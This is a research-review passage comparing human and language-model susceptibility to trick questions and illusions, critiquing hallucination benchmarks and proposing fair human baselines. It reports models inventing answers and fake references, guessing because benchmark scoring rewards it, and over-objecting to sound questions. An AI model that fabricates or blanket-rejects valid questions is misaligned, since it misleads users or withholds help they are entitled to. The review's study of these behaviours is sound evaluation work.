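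However, the human answers are very short. Supporting an invented law takes one word, and claiming to know "subjunctive scaling" takes one tick. A model asked an open question about the Public Affairs Act may describe what the act does, when it passed and who proposed it. In Cincinnati, 33% of people took a side on the act, but we don't know how many of them would have written a paragraph about its contents. Probably far fewer would have, if adults resemble the children who answered yes-or-no nonsense questions but not open ones. Using the 33% as a baseline for a model's paragraph would therefore make the model look more human than it is.

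The longest answers people invented here are their reasons for choosing photographs that had been swapped, and even those described a face they were looking at. The man who said he liked blondes was holding a photograph of a blonde woman. The made-up rules for a retirement account, mentioned earlier, are closer to what models do because they include specific figures with nothing to support them, but there is no rate for how often people invent such rules.

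None of these experiments asked people for a source, so they can't show how often people invent one. A model may support a false claim with an invented article, complete with authors, a journal and page numbers. People can do this too, but it usually takes deliberate effort, and they would normally know they were lying. An invented reference is also more harmful than an unfounded opinion, because readers treat references as evidence that someone has checked the claim.

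To compare people and the model fairly, researchers would ask both the same open questions about a mix of real and invented laws, requesting a description of each law and a source. They would then count how often people and the model declined, invented details or invented a reference. Until someone collects those figures, the surveys can provide a baseline only for short answers, such as whether a model will take a side on a law that does not exist.

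## Giving language models the tests that fool people

Researchers have given language models many of the items that fool people, including questions with a false word, depth-charge sentences and random sentences that sound profound. Most of these studies date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are long out of date, so their scores may not apply to current models. Their methods still matter because the choice of items and the scoring could determine whether a model looked better or worse than people.

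*Deflating Deflationism* reports that early or smaller models often answered "two" to the Moses question, apparently by matching it to a familiar pattern. But the question itself is a poor test because it is so famous. A model that answers "It was Noah" may have learned that reply from an article about the illusion.

### Fifty new trick questions

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) avoided this problem by using 50 new questions written by freelancers who did not know the study's purpose. One asks where on their bodies whales have their gills, although whales have lungs. The researchers gave the questions to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 onwards and added GPT-4 in a later version of the paper.

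Another question asks which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid. The researchers scored the answer "Antoni Gaudí" as "intuitive", meaning the respondent had missed the mistake. A reply that recognised the mistake, for instance by saying that the church is in Barcelona, was "correct", and everything else was "atypical". Whenever a model gave the intuitive answer, they asked it in a new conversation where the church is. If it didn't answer correctly, they reclassified its original answer as "atypical".

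| Respondent | Intuitive | Correct | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to check for invalid assumptions | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | – | 74% | – |
| GPT-4 | – | 88% | – |

The human figures come from 455 online participants who each answered one of these questions, about nine people per question. Hagendorff and colleagues don't report checking whether participants knew the relevant facts, so the 64% includes people who didn't know where the Sagrada Familia is. The true human illusion rate must have been lower, which would make GPT-3 look worse by comparison. However, GPT-3's 72% comes from only 50 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 83%, so the study doesn't clearly show that GPT-3 was easier to fool than people.

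GPT-4's lead over people is far too large to be chance, but some of it may come from knowing more facts. Ignorance explained very little of the illusion in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, which used familiar topics, though it could explain more in this comparison.

Starting a new conversation before the knowledge check prevents the model from repeating the false word from the earlier question, as people sometimes do in human studies. But one follow-up question is a weak test of whether a model can produce the right answer. Kim and colleagues found that it took about ten rewordings of a question to get a stable result. Some of the models that failed Hagendorff and colleagues' single follow-up might have passed a reworded version, in which case the check removed some real illusions from the count.

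Adding "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions" tripled the number of correct answers GPT-3 gave (third row of the table). But all 50 questions were faulty, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Kamas and colleagues found that a change of task mainly made people more willing to object, and the same may be true of GPT-3. Showing GPT-3 ten or more other trick questions with their correct answers raised its score to over 64%, but this result has the same weakness, because every example taught it to object.

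ChatGPT and GPT-4 did well without such help, and without writing out their reasoning first. Hagendorff and colleagues doubt that size explains the improvement, since ChatGPT-3.5 was probably about as large as GPT-3. They suggest that training on human feedback may have contributed. They also question whether a model should always object to small mistakes, since people let them pass to keep a conversation flowing.

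Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this comparison with a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers) or with any model from 2026. Kim and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that semantic illusions have not been widely explored in language models. A repeat would need harder questions, because GPT-4 left little room for improvement on the original ones. It would also need questions without errors, to measure false alarms.

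### A different set of questions, and the opposite result

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, used 54 trivia questions from Hannon and Daneman's study of people. Each question had a sound version, a version with a closely related false word (a "strong impostor") and one with a less related false word (a "weak impostor"). For example, one question described Snoopy, the cartoon dog, as a dog, a cat or a mouse. The models had to answer the question or, if they detected an error, say "wrong". This is how often they reported one:

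| Model | Sound question | Strong impostor | Weak impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | 0% | 13% | 17% |
| Vicuna, an open-source chatbot | 0.2% | 2.2% | 1.7% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT, like people, tends to overlook false words that are close in meaning to the right ones, but their evidence is weak. Closeness in meaning made a difference of only four percentage points, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out questions that earlier papers had printed as examples. In Hannon and Daneman's study, the difference was 11 or 12 points.

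ChatGPT also did much worse overall than Hannon and Daneman's participants, who answered between 53% and 68% of the faulty questions correctly. On Hagendorff and colleagues' questions, by contrast, roughly the same chatbot, ChatGPT-3.5, scored 74% and people scored 26%.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Hagendorff and colleagues accepted any reply that recognised the error, but Cai and colleagues' models had to say "wrong". Cai and colleagues may therefore not have counted errors that ChatGPT corrected without using that word. ChatGPT also never objected to a sound question, so it may have detected more errors than it reported. The people in the two studies may have differed in what they knew, too. Neither ranking reliably shows how ChatGPT compared with people until someone tests the same people and the same model on both sets of questions.

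### Sentences that only seem to make sense

Some researchers have studied a model's reaction to a sentence without asking it anything. For *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, Zhang and colleagues used the probabilities that four models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3) assign to words. A word's surprisal is high when the model considers it unlikely in that position:

surprisal = −log P(word | context)

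GPT-2 and GPT-3 use only the preceding words as context, while BERT and RoBERTa also use the words that follow. Perplexity summarises surprisal over the whole sentence. A model shows an illusion if a senseless sentence that people tend to accept gets a lower score than a similar sentence that people readily reject. The table shows how many of the four models did this.

| Sentence | By surprisal of a key word | By perplexity |
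|---|---|---|
| "More teenagers have used Tiktok than I have" | 0 | 2 |
| "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" | 2 | 0 |
| "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear" | 4 | 0 |

The third sentence is ungrammatical because "ever" needs a negative word that applies to the main clause, and here "no" applies only to the villagers. People tend to accept it only when they have to judge quickly or read word by word. Zhang and colleagues tentatively conclude that models are more susceptible to illusions of grammar than to illusions of meaning. But this depends on the measure, since no model showed the grammatical illusion when measured by perplexity. Models also showed the effect with "never" and "didn't", which do not produce it in people.

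A model that avoids an illusion of meaning hasn't necessarily understood the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues tested sentences with "too … to not", the models preferred the implausible versions to the plausible ones, so they seem to have handled the negatives poorly. Models are also susceptible to some illusions of meaning. Zeng and Doumas (2024) found in *Illusion of Plausibility with Large Language Models* that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were susceptible to one in which a distracting word makes an implausible sentence seem more plausible.

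Asking a model about a sentence gives more direct evidence of how it interprets the sentence. Cai and colleagues gave ChatGPT sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and asked whether the daughter had received anything. ChatGPT chose the sensible interpretation 92% of the time when a "to" was missing, as in that example, but only 56% of the time when there was an extra "to", as in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". People also choose the sensible interpretation more often when a "to" is missing than when there is an extra one.

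The closest thing to a replication with reasoning models is a study by Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. They showed people and 31 models depth-charge sentences followed by a question such as "Can you ignore head injuries?" The literal answer is "yes", which people gave 28% of the time, OpenAI's o3 64% and GPT-5 83%. Guessing would produce about 50%, so most people must have actively chosen the sensible but non-literal meaning.

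People and models faced unequal conditions. People saw the sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and had five seconds to answer. The models received the whole sentence, along with worked examples of other types of sentence. However, Paape's participants accepted most such sentences even without a time limit, so time pressure probably does not explain the whole gap. A "no" may also be a sensible repair of the sentence rather than a mistake.

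More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5 on depth-charge sentences. Its score fell by one point when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high, while o3's rose by eight. Reasoning helped GPT-5 much more with sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which at first seems to mean that the man hunted the deer. GPT-5's score on these rose from 32% to 87%, while people scored 13%.

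The evidence on comparative illusions such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did" is less direct. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) compared 48 of these with sentences that make sense. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote roughly 1,000 to 1,800 more tokens (words or parts of words) on average when reasoning about the illusions. These sentences were evidently harder for the model, but the longer reasoning doesn't show whether it noticed that they make no sense.

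### Random sentences and the middle of the scale

In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023) asked models to rate how profound they found the pseudo-profound statements from Pennycook and colleagues' second study. GPT-4's ratings averaged 3.70 out of 5, compared with 2.56 for people. The human average is slightly higher than the 2.46 given earlier for random sentences, probably because it includes ratings of Deepak Chopra's tweets.

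Herrera-Berg and colleagues treat a rating of 3 as the line between not profound and profound. In their interpretation, people correctly rated the statements as not profound, while GPT-4 rated them as profound. The scale's labels do not support this, because only a rating of 1 means "not at all profound" and the human average falls between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound".

The average also does not show how many people rejected the statements. An average of 2.56 could come from 44% of the ratings being 2 and 56% being 3, in which case nobody called the statements meaningless. It could also come from 61% being 1 and 39% being 5, in which case most ratings were outright rejections. GPT-4 clearly gave higher ratings than people did, but these averages do not show that people recognized the statements as meaningless and GPT-4 failed to.

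GPT-4 also rated mundane and motivational statements as more profound than people did, by a similar amount, so it seems to overrate statements in general rather than nonsense in particular. Several other models, however, overrated the pseudo-profound statements most. Tk-Instruct gave low ratings to everything, including the motivational quotations, so its low ratings for nonsense aren't evidence of good judgement.

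Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step did not help. Giving it one or three examples lowered its ratings of the pseudo-profound statements to about the human level, without significantly changing its ratings of the others. This suggests that GPT-4 could tell the statements apart but lacked a standard for how strictly to rate them. Training on human feedback may also have contributed to the high ratings, because Llama 2 rated every type of statement higher with that training than without it.

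Nobody appears to have published a repeat with reasoning models or 2026 models, so GPT-4's 3.70 is not good evidence that current models are easily impressed by nonsense.

### Seeing illusions where there are none

A model can also go wrong by seeing a trick where there is none. Ullman (2024) tested this in *The Illusion-Illusion* with pictures that resemble famous optical illusions but are not illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Ullman kept the arrowheads but made one line much longer. He also replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck.

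GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the three models that best recognised the real illusions, also described most of the ten fakes as illusions, so they produced many false alarms as well as many hits. They also described some plain control images as illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they called all or nearly all of the fakes illusions. That wording made it a false-premise question, and the models answered as if the premise were true.

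Ullman scored the replies himself and assumed that people would get every picture right. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) tested 52 people as well as the models, and asked both how the shapes looked and how they really were. On real illusions, GPT-4o got both answers right for 75% of the images, and people did for 62.5%. But on fake versions of the images it had got right, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly only 14% of the time, and Claude 3.5 never did. Both models usually gave the same answers as for the real illusion.

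The people scored 100% on the fakes, but the researchers counted only the most common human answer to each question. This hides individual mistakes, so the 100% is not comparable with one person's score. The models' failures were still real, and a test with only genuine illusions would have made GPT-4o look better than people.

Newer models do better on a related test. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 newly drawn versions of 25 illusions, with reasoning on and off. When asked about the physical facts, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Sonnet nearly always noticed a real 10% difference in length, size or brightness, as did Haiku with reasoning on. With reasoning off, Haiku noticed it only 77% of the time.

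However, the images with those real differences lacked the arrowheads or other features that cause the illusion. Watanabe therefore did not test whether the models would deny a real difference in a picture that looks like a famous illusion, which was Ullman's question. The models also still gave some false alarms. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, three notched discs seem to outline a triangle. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, so that people should see no triangle, the models still reported one 90% to 100% of the time.

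The same thing happens with text. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it.

| Respondent | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
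|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The people had no time limit, but none of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the altered riddles. A model that has learned to expect tricks could also object to a sound question about Noah, and a test made up entirely of faulty questions would reward this habit of objecting.

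### When the items are in the training data

The internet text used to train models can include famous test items, their answers and papers about them, which researchers call contamination. Fascendini and colleagues looked for it by giving models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, but the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

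Contamination does not always matter. *CogGym* (2026) compared models with people on psychology experiments and found that recognising a study did not seem to affect how closely a model's answers matched human data. When given a study's test materials and asked to name the published paper, proprietary models gave the exact title only 3.26% of the time and open-weight models 0.11%. But a model can know the answer to the Moses question without being able to name Erickson and Mattson's paper, so failing to name the source is poor evidence that an item is new to the model.

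A better check is to compare old items with new ones of the same kind. Herrera-Berg and colleagues generated 30 new pseudo-profound statements with the original method and made another 30 by swapping words between the old ones. The ratings did not differ, so prior exposure to the published sentences probably does not explain GPT-4's high ratings. Cai and colleagues dropped items quoted in papers, which is easier but can miss items that appeared elsewhere online.

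New Moses-type questions should still use well-known facts, but the combination of fact and false word has to be new. Each question also needs a correct version that differs only in that word, so that a model cannot succeed by treating every question in a familiar style as a trick. Researchers then have to test the new questions on people, because the published results for people would not apply to these questions.

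Hagendorff and colleagues put all 50 of their questions online, so later models may have trained on them. If a 2026 model scored 100%, it would be hard to tell whether it had detected the errors or memorized the questions. Researchers who want to repeat the comparison should write new questions and keep them private until they have tested every model.

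## Adding a human baseline to a hallucination benchmark

Psychologists wrote the Moses question and the depth-charge sentences to study people, and AI researchers later borrowed them. Hallucination benchmarks, by contrast, usually rank models on questions written to trip up models, often without giving the same questions to a comparable group of people. If a model objects to 48% of nonsense questions, readers then have to guess whether people would do any better.

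### Nonsense questions for GPT-3

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 simple questions that became steadily stranger. GPT-3 answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but also that the sun has one. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* lists more of GPT-3's answers, including that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker thought that GPT-3 could hold a normal conversation but did not quite know how to say that a question was nonsense.

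The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published similar examples in *The Economist* in 2022. He and a colleague asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter took such answers as a sign that the model was unaware of its own ignorance.

The LessWrong forum user rictic replied that GPT-3 could object if the prompt allowed it to. Willison's *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* quotes the prompt, which told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions and to answer questions about real events. Rictic claimed that GPT-3 could often tell the two apart with this prompt. If so, its earlier answers reflected the task as much as the model. Similarly, Kamas and colleagues' students caught more false words once they no longer had to answer the questions.

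Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. If so, it would also respond "yo be real" to an odd but meaningful question, such as how many pianos would fit in a bus. A test of the prompt therefore has to include such questions as well as nonsense.

Lacker and Hofstadter assumed that people would object to bizarre questions. That is probably right for the question about the sun's eyes, but both adults and children often try to answer such questions, and there is no usable estimate of how often adults do.

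### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench turns this kind of test into a ranking. According to *BullshitBench v2* (Gostev, 2026), the current version has 100 nonsense questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as citing a plausible framework that does not exist or applying a real mechanism where it has no meaning. The terminology is mostly real, so the questions look professional.

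Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every response. It gets 2 points for clear pushback, 1 for raising a problem but still working with the premise, and 0 for treating the nonsense as valid. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reported the first results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of responses with clear pushback ran from 2% to 91%:

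| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

By 7 May 2026, Gostev had published results for 156 combinations. The newest entry, the chat version of GPT-5.5, clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Its objection rate is therefore 34% if only clear rejections count, or 73% if partial challenges count too. Newer models have since been released, so the ranking is out of date, though the method may still apply.

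Arena found that more reasoning did not reliably help and made several models worse. It suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer rather than to check whether the question should be answered.

An anonymous analysis, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, blames the scoring instead. It compared each of 25 models at different reasoning levels and found that reasoning helped eight, hurt 11 and made no significant difference to six. Graders have to decide whether the answer outweighs the pushback, which puts long responses at a disadvantage. Reasoning made most models outside the Claude family write longer responses. For example, without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro flatly rejected one legal question and scored 2. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent", started to answer it and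 scored 0.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Across the 25 pairs, longer responses tended to score lower (correlation −0.38), but this could be chance in so small a sample. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a model that accepts a nonsense question has more to write about. Even if the model recognizes beforehand that a question makes no sense, a user who reads that the question is magnificent doesn't learn that.

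The critique is more convincing when it argues that the benchmark doesn't measure detection itself. Gostev's charts call the share of clear pushback a "detection rate", but a model can notice the problem and still answer as if the question made sense. Asked about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, Gemini 2.0 Flash said that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three graders gave the response 0. About 6% of the responses that scored 0 contain an explicit sign of detection. Regrading these as partial challenges would raise the average only from 1.35 to 1.36 for Anthropic's models and from 0.77 to 0.78 for OpenAI's.

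Some evidence also suggests that clear pushback deserves more credit than a hint, because a response can count as pushback and still leave most readers uncorrected. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had 300 people rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. Among English speakers, 28.7% of the final ratings were "inaccurate" when the response pushed back only indirectly, compared with 46.7% when it explicitly refuted the statement. The German results were similar, but Chinese speakers did not show the same pattern.

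The graders are another source of error. The critique found that they disagreed on 30% of responses. GPT-5.2 also scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher on the two-point scale than the other two graders did. Errors of this size make small differences between models unreliable, but they don't explain a gap between 91% and 48%.

The benchmark's largest gap is that all 100 prompts are nonsense, so a program that always replied "This question makes no sense" would rank first. Neither Gostev nor Arena reports a human score, and it would be hard to get a meaningful one from the general public. Someone who has never read a board resolution may reasonably assume that "fiduciary intensity" is a legal term, and would then be accepting it out of ignorance rather than because of a semantic illusion.

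### The human figures behind better-known benchmarks

Some hallucination benchmarks do report a human figure, but it can mean something quite different from what its place beside the models' scores suggests.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for "human performance". That 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Lin and colleagues collected this person's answers partly to check their answer key.

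The baseline came from one person, so it doesn't show how much people vary. That person could also look things up, which GPT-3 could not. The selection of questions favoured the person too. Lin and colleagues arrived at 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping those it consistently got right, and they did no such filtering based on the person's answers. People without internet access would presumably score well below 94%, since the questions were written to catch misconceptions that some people hold.

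TruthfulQA has a kind of control. Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to remove the misconception, for example by asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. GPT-3 did well on these, so the form of the questions did not cause its errors on the originals.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with one correct answer. A typical question asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Two people had to agree on each answer. To find mistakes in the answer key, a third person then answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and matched the key on 94.4%. Of the 56 apparent errors, 15 were mistakes by the automatic grader, 13 were mistakes by the third person, and 28 were real problems with the questions.

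The third person consulted sources, while the models answered from memory, so comparing 94.4% with the 42.7% scored by the best model, o1-preview, is like comparing an open-book exam with a closed-book one. A closed-book human score would probably be close to zero, which would make the models look superhuman without showing whether they are honest. A more useful human baseline would be how often people who don't know an answer make one up when they could say they don't know. The participants wouldn't need to be linguists, since anyone can say they have never heard of Comrie's wife.

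Two later sets keep the closed-book format. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions that Wikipedia can answer on topics users really ask about. The 94.4% figure is no better a baseline for these sets than for SimpleQA.

The false-premise benchmark CREPE uses questions that people posted to a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 25% of them assume something false. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* found a lower share, about 13%, in 100 questions that people had put to chatbots. These percentages show how often people ask false-premise questions, not how often they would notice a false premise. They still indicate how many false premises a realistic test should contain. FalseQA, from 2023, pairs false-premise questions with sound ones, so it can at least reveal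 false alarms.

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and had two English speakers check a selection by rating how plausible the items sounded. The six main models treated an invented item as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. Models that more often declined to answer about invented terms also tended to decline more often about real ones, so some of their apparent honesty was a general reluctance to answer.

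The closest human figure comes from a study by Paulhus and colleagues, in which students claimed to know 25% of invented items at least slightly. But the students only rated their familiarity on a scale and were not asked to explain what the items meant.

### Why grading can reward guessing

A benchmark's scoring also affects whether a model invents an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

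Their explanation has two parts. The first is about pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of plausible errors and has to sort them. A language model can do this job by accepting every statement to which it assigns a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

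rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real ones, which is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. If a birthday never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the true date from the others, so the model can only guess. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

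The second part of the argument addresses why models still fail to answer "I don't know" after further training, which the first part does not explain. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is never worse. Kalai and colleagues compare this with students who bluff in exams, and argue that people learn the value of admitting ignorance outside school, whereas models are always taking a test.

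A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(k + 1). Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty of 9 as one possibility, which makes an answer worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Applying it to three of the models they tested changes the ranking:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Average score with a penalty of 9 |
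|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −5.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −1.7 |

Claude 3 Haiku answered the fewest questions correctly but scored highest because it usually declined to answer. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, which is higher than all three models' scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody told the models about the penalty for wrong answers.

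Kalai and colleagues are surely right about the incentive, but how much hallucination it causes is less clear. Developers compete on much the same benchmarks, yet GPT-4o declined to answer 1% of the SimpleQA questions and Claude 3 Haiku declined 75%, so developers' other choices evidently matter a great deal too.

A human baseline needs to give people and the model the same scoring rule. A bonus for correct answers with no deduction for wrong ones encourages people to guess. Speckmann and Unkelbach made gains and losses equal, so answering was worthwhile only for students who were more than 50% sure. BullshitBench has the opposite incentive to most benchmarks, because objecting can never lower the score.

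### How to build a fair baseline

Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines should separate competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does under particular conditions. The Moses illusion is a failure of performance, since people who answer "two" know the ark was Noah's. It is unfair to excuse such failures in people but treat the same failure in a model as proof that the model understands nothing. Firestone recommends putting both under the same constraints as far as possible.

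Andrew Lampinen showed how much unequal preparation can affect a comparison between people and language models. An earlier study had found that people handled grammar in deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but the people had received training for the task and the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt, with much less content than the human training, the models did better than the people.

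Cameron Buckner argues that researchers often measure animals and machines against an idealised person who never gets bored or misled. Ullman did this by assuming that people would get every picture right, and TruthfulQA comes close by relying on a single participant with internet access. Avoiding the problem requires testing actual people under stated conditions.

Kevin Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines in 2025, used it to review 115 existing baselines, and found shortcomings in how researchers designed and reported them. BullshitBench is a good example for working out what a better baseline would involve.

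Each nonsense question first needs a sensible version of the same length and tone. For example, "fiduciary intensity" could become "fiduciary duty", with the rest adjusted so that the question has an answer. Each person should see only one version of each pair, because seeing both would make the nonsense easier to spot. Half the questions could be sensible in the first run, but a second run with about 13% nonsense would be closer to ordinary use. The proportion matters because people notice fewer errors when errors are rare.

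The choice of human participants depends on the aim of the comparison. Lawyers should answer the legal questions and physicists the physics questions if the aim is to learn whether a model misses things it has the knowledge to catch. If the aim is to learn whether a model would catch nonsense that its users would miss, the participants should be ordinary users. Averaging the two groups' scores would not serve either aim.

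People and models should receive identical instructions. BullshitBench measures what models do when a user just asks a question, so people should not be warned that some questions are senseless unless the models are warned too. It is worth testing both groups with and without the warning, because the way a request is framed can change how often models object. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, most of the seven models challenged a false statement less often when a student wanted search terms for it than when someone asked directly whether it was true. People looking for search terms might well let it pass too, and only a human group given the same task could show how often.

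People and models should also have similar tools and time. If a model is allowed to search the web, people should be too. Their time can't be matched exactly, because a model can write a thousand words of reasoning in seconds, but researchers can at least report how scores change as each group gets more time.

In the knowledge check, researchers would separately ask the lawyers whether "fiduciary intensity" is an established term. Asking after the main task could distort the answers, as in the Moses experiments, and asking before it would alert them to the false term. Researchers could instead ask a second group of lawyers with similar experience, which would at least show how widely lawyers know the fact. For a model, it is enough to ask the question in a new conversation.

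Graders should not know which responses came from people. This is difficult because people write much less than models, so length can give them away. The BullshitBench graders may also favour short responses, in which case a lawyer who typed "never heard of it" could outscore a model that explained the problem in its fourth paragraph. Researchers could limit both people and models to three sentences, or have human graders recheck a sample.

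A baseline needs enough people as well as enough questions. Hagendorff and colleagues' study had about nine people per question. If half the population would object to a question, an estimate from nine people could easily be wrong by 33 percentage points. The margin falls to about 18 points with 30 people and 10 with 100. A study that needs only the overall average can use fewer people per question, but it still needs more than one participant, however many questions each one answers.

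Finally, readers need to know how the human baseline was measured to interpret it. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. It should also describe any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why. TruthfulQA would meet most of these criteria, since Lin and colleagues describe their one participant. But readers can't properly interpret the 94% when others repeat it without that description.

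### Why the model with fewer hits can be better

Suppose a benchmark now has sound questions as well as nonsense. Model A objects to 80% of the nonsense questions and 5% of the sound ones, while Model B objects to 95% and 40%. A benchmark that contained only nonsense would put Model B well ahead. The measures of sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) reverse this:

- Model A: d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.5, with c ≈ 0.4
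- Model B: d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.40) = 1.64 + 0.25 ≈ 1.9, with c ≈ −0.7

Model B catches more nonsense because it objects more readily, but it is worse at telling nonsense from sense. If Model A objected readily enough to catch 95% of the nonsense, as Model B does, the formula predicts that it would reject only about 20% of the sound questions, half as many as Model B. Changing the instructions might be enough, since instructions seem to affect readiness to object more than they affect sensitivity.

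The difference matters more when nonsense is rare. Among 1,000 questions of which 13% are faulty, the two models would do the following:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions caught, out of 130 | 104 | 124 |
| Faulty questions missed | 26 | 6 |
| Sound questions wrongly rejected, out of 870 | 44 | 348 |
| Share of objections that are correct | 71% | 26% |

Model B catches about 20 more faulty questions but rejects about 300 more sound ones. It would be the better choice only if missing a faulty question did at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That could be true of a system that checks drug doses, but is unlikely to be true of one that answers homework questions.

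Real systems show the same trade-off. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* had models judge whether individual premises were true. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's own device with 110 false-premise questions and 150 answerable ones. The d′ and c here follow from their published rates:

| System and task | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
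|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, judging premises with all the retrieved text | 99% | 87% | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, judging premises with web search | 94% | 24% | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| On-device model, answering questions | 31% | 0.7% | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Llama has the highest hit rate and the lowest sensitivity because it rejected nearly everything. The on-device model invented answers to 69% of the false-premise questions, which *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* attributes to a failure to recognise them. Its d′ suggests it may recognise more of them than its answers indicate, but this depends on a single false alarm in 150 questions, and the answerable questions may have been easy. The third row comes from a different test, so the results don't establish that the on-device model outperforms Llama.

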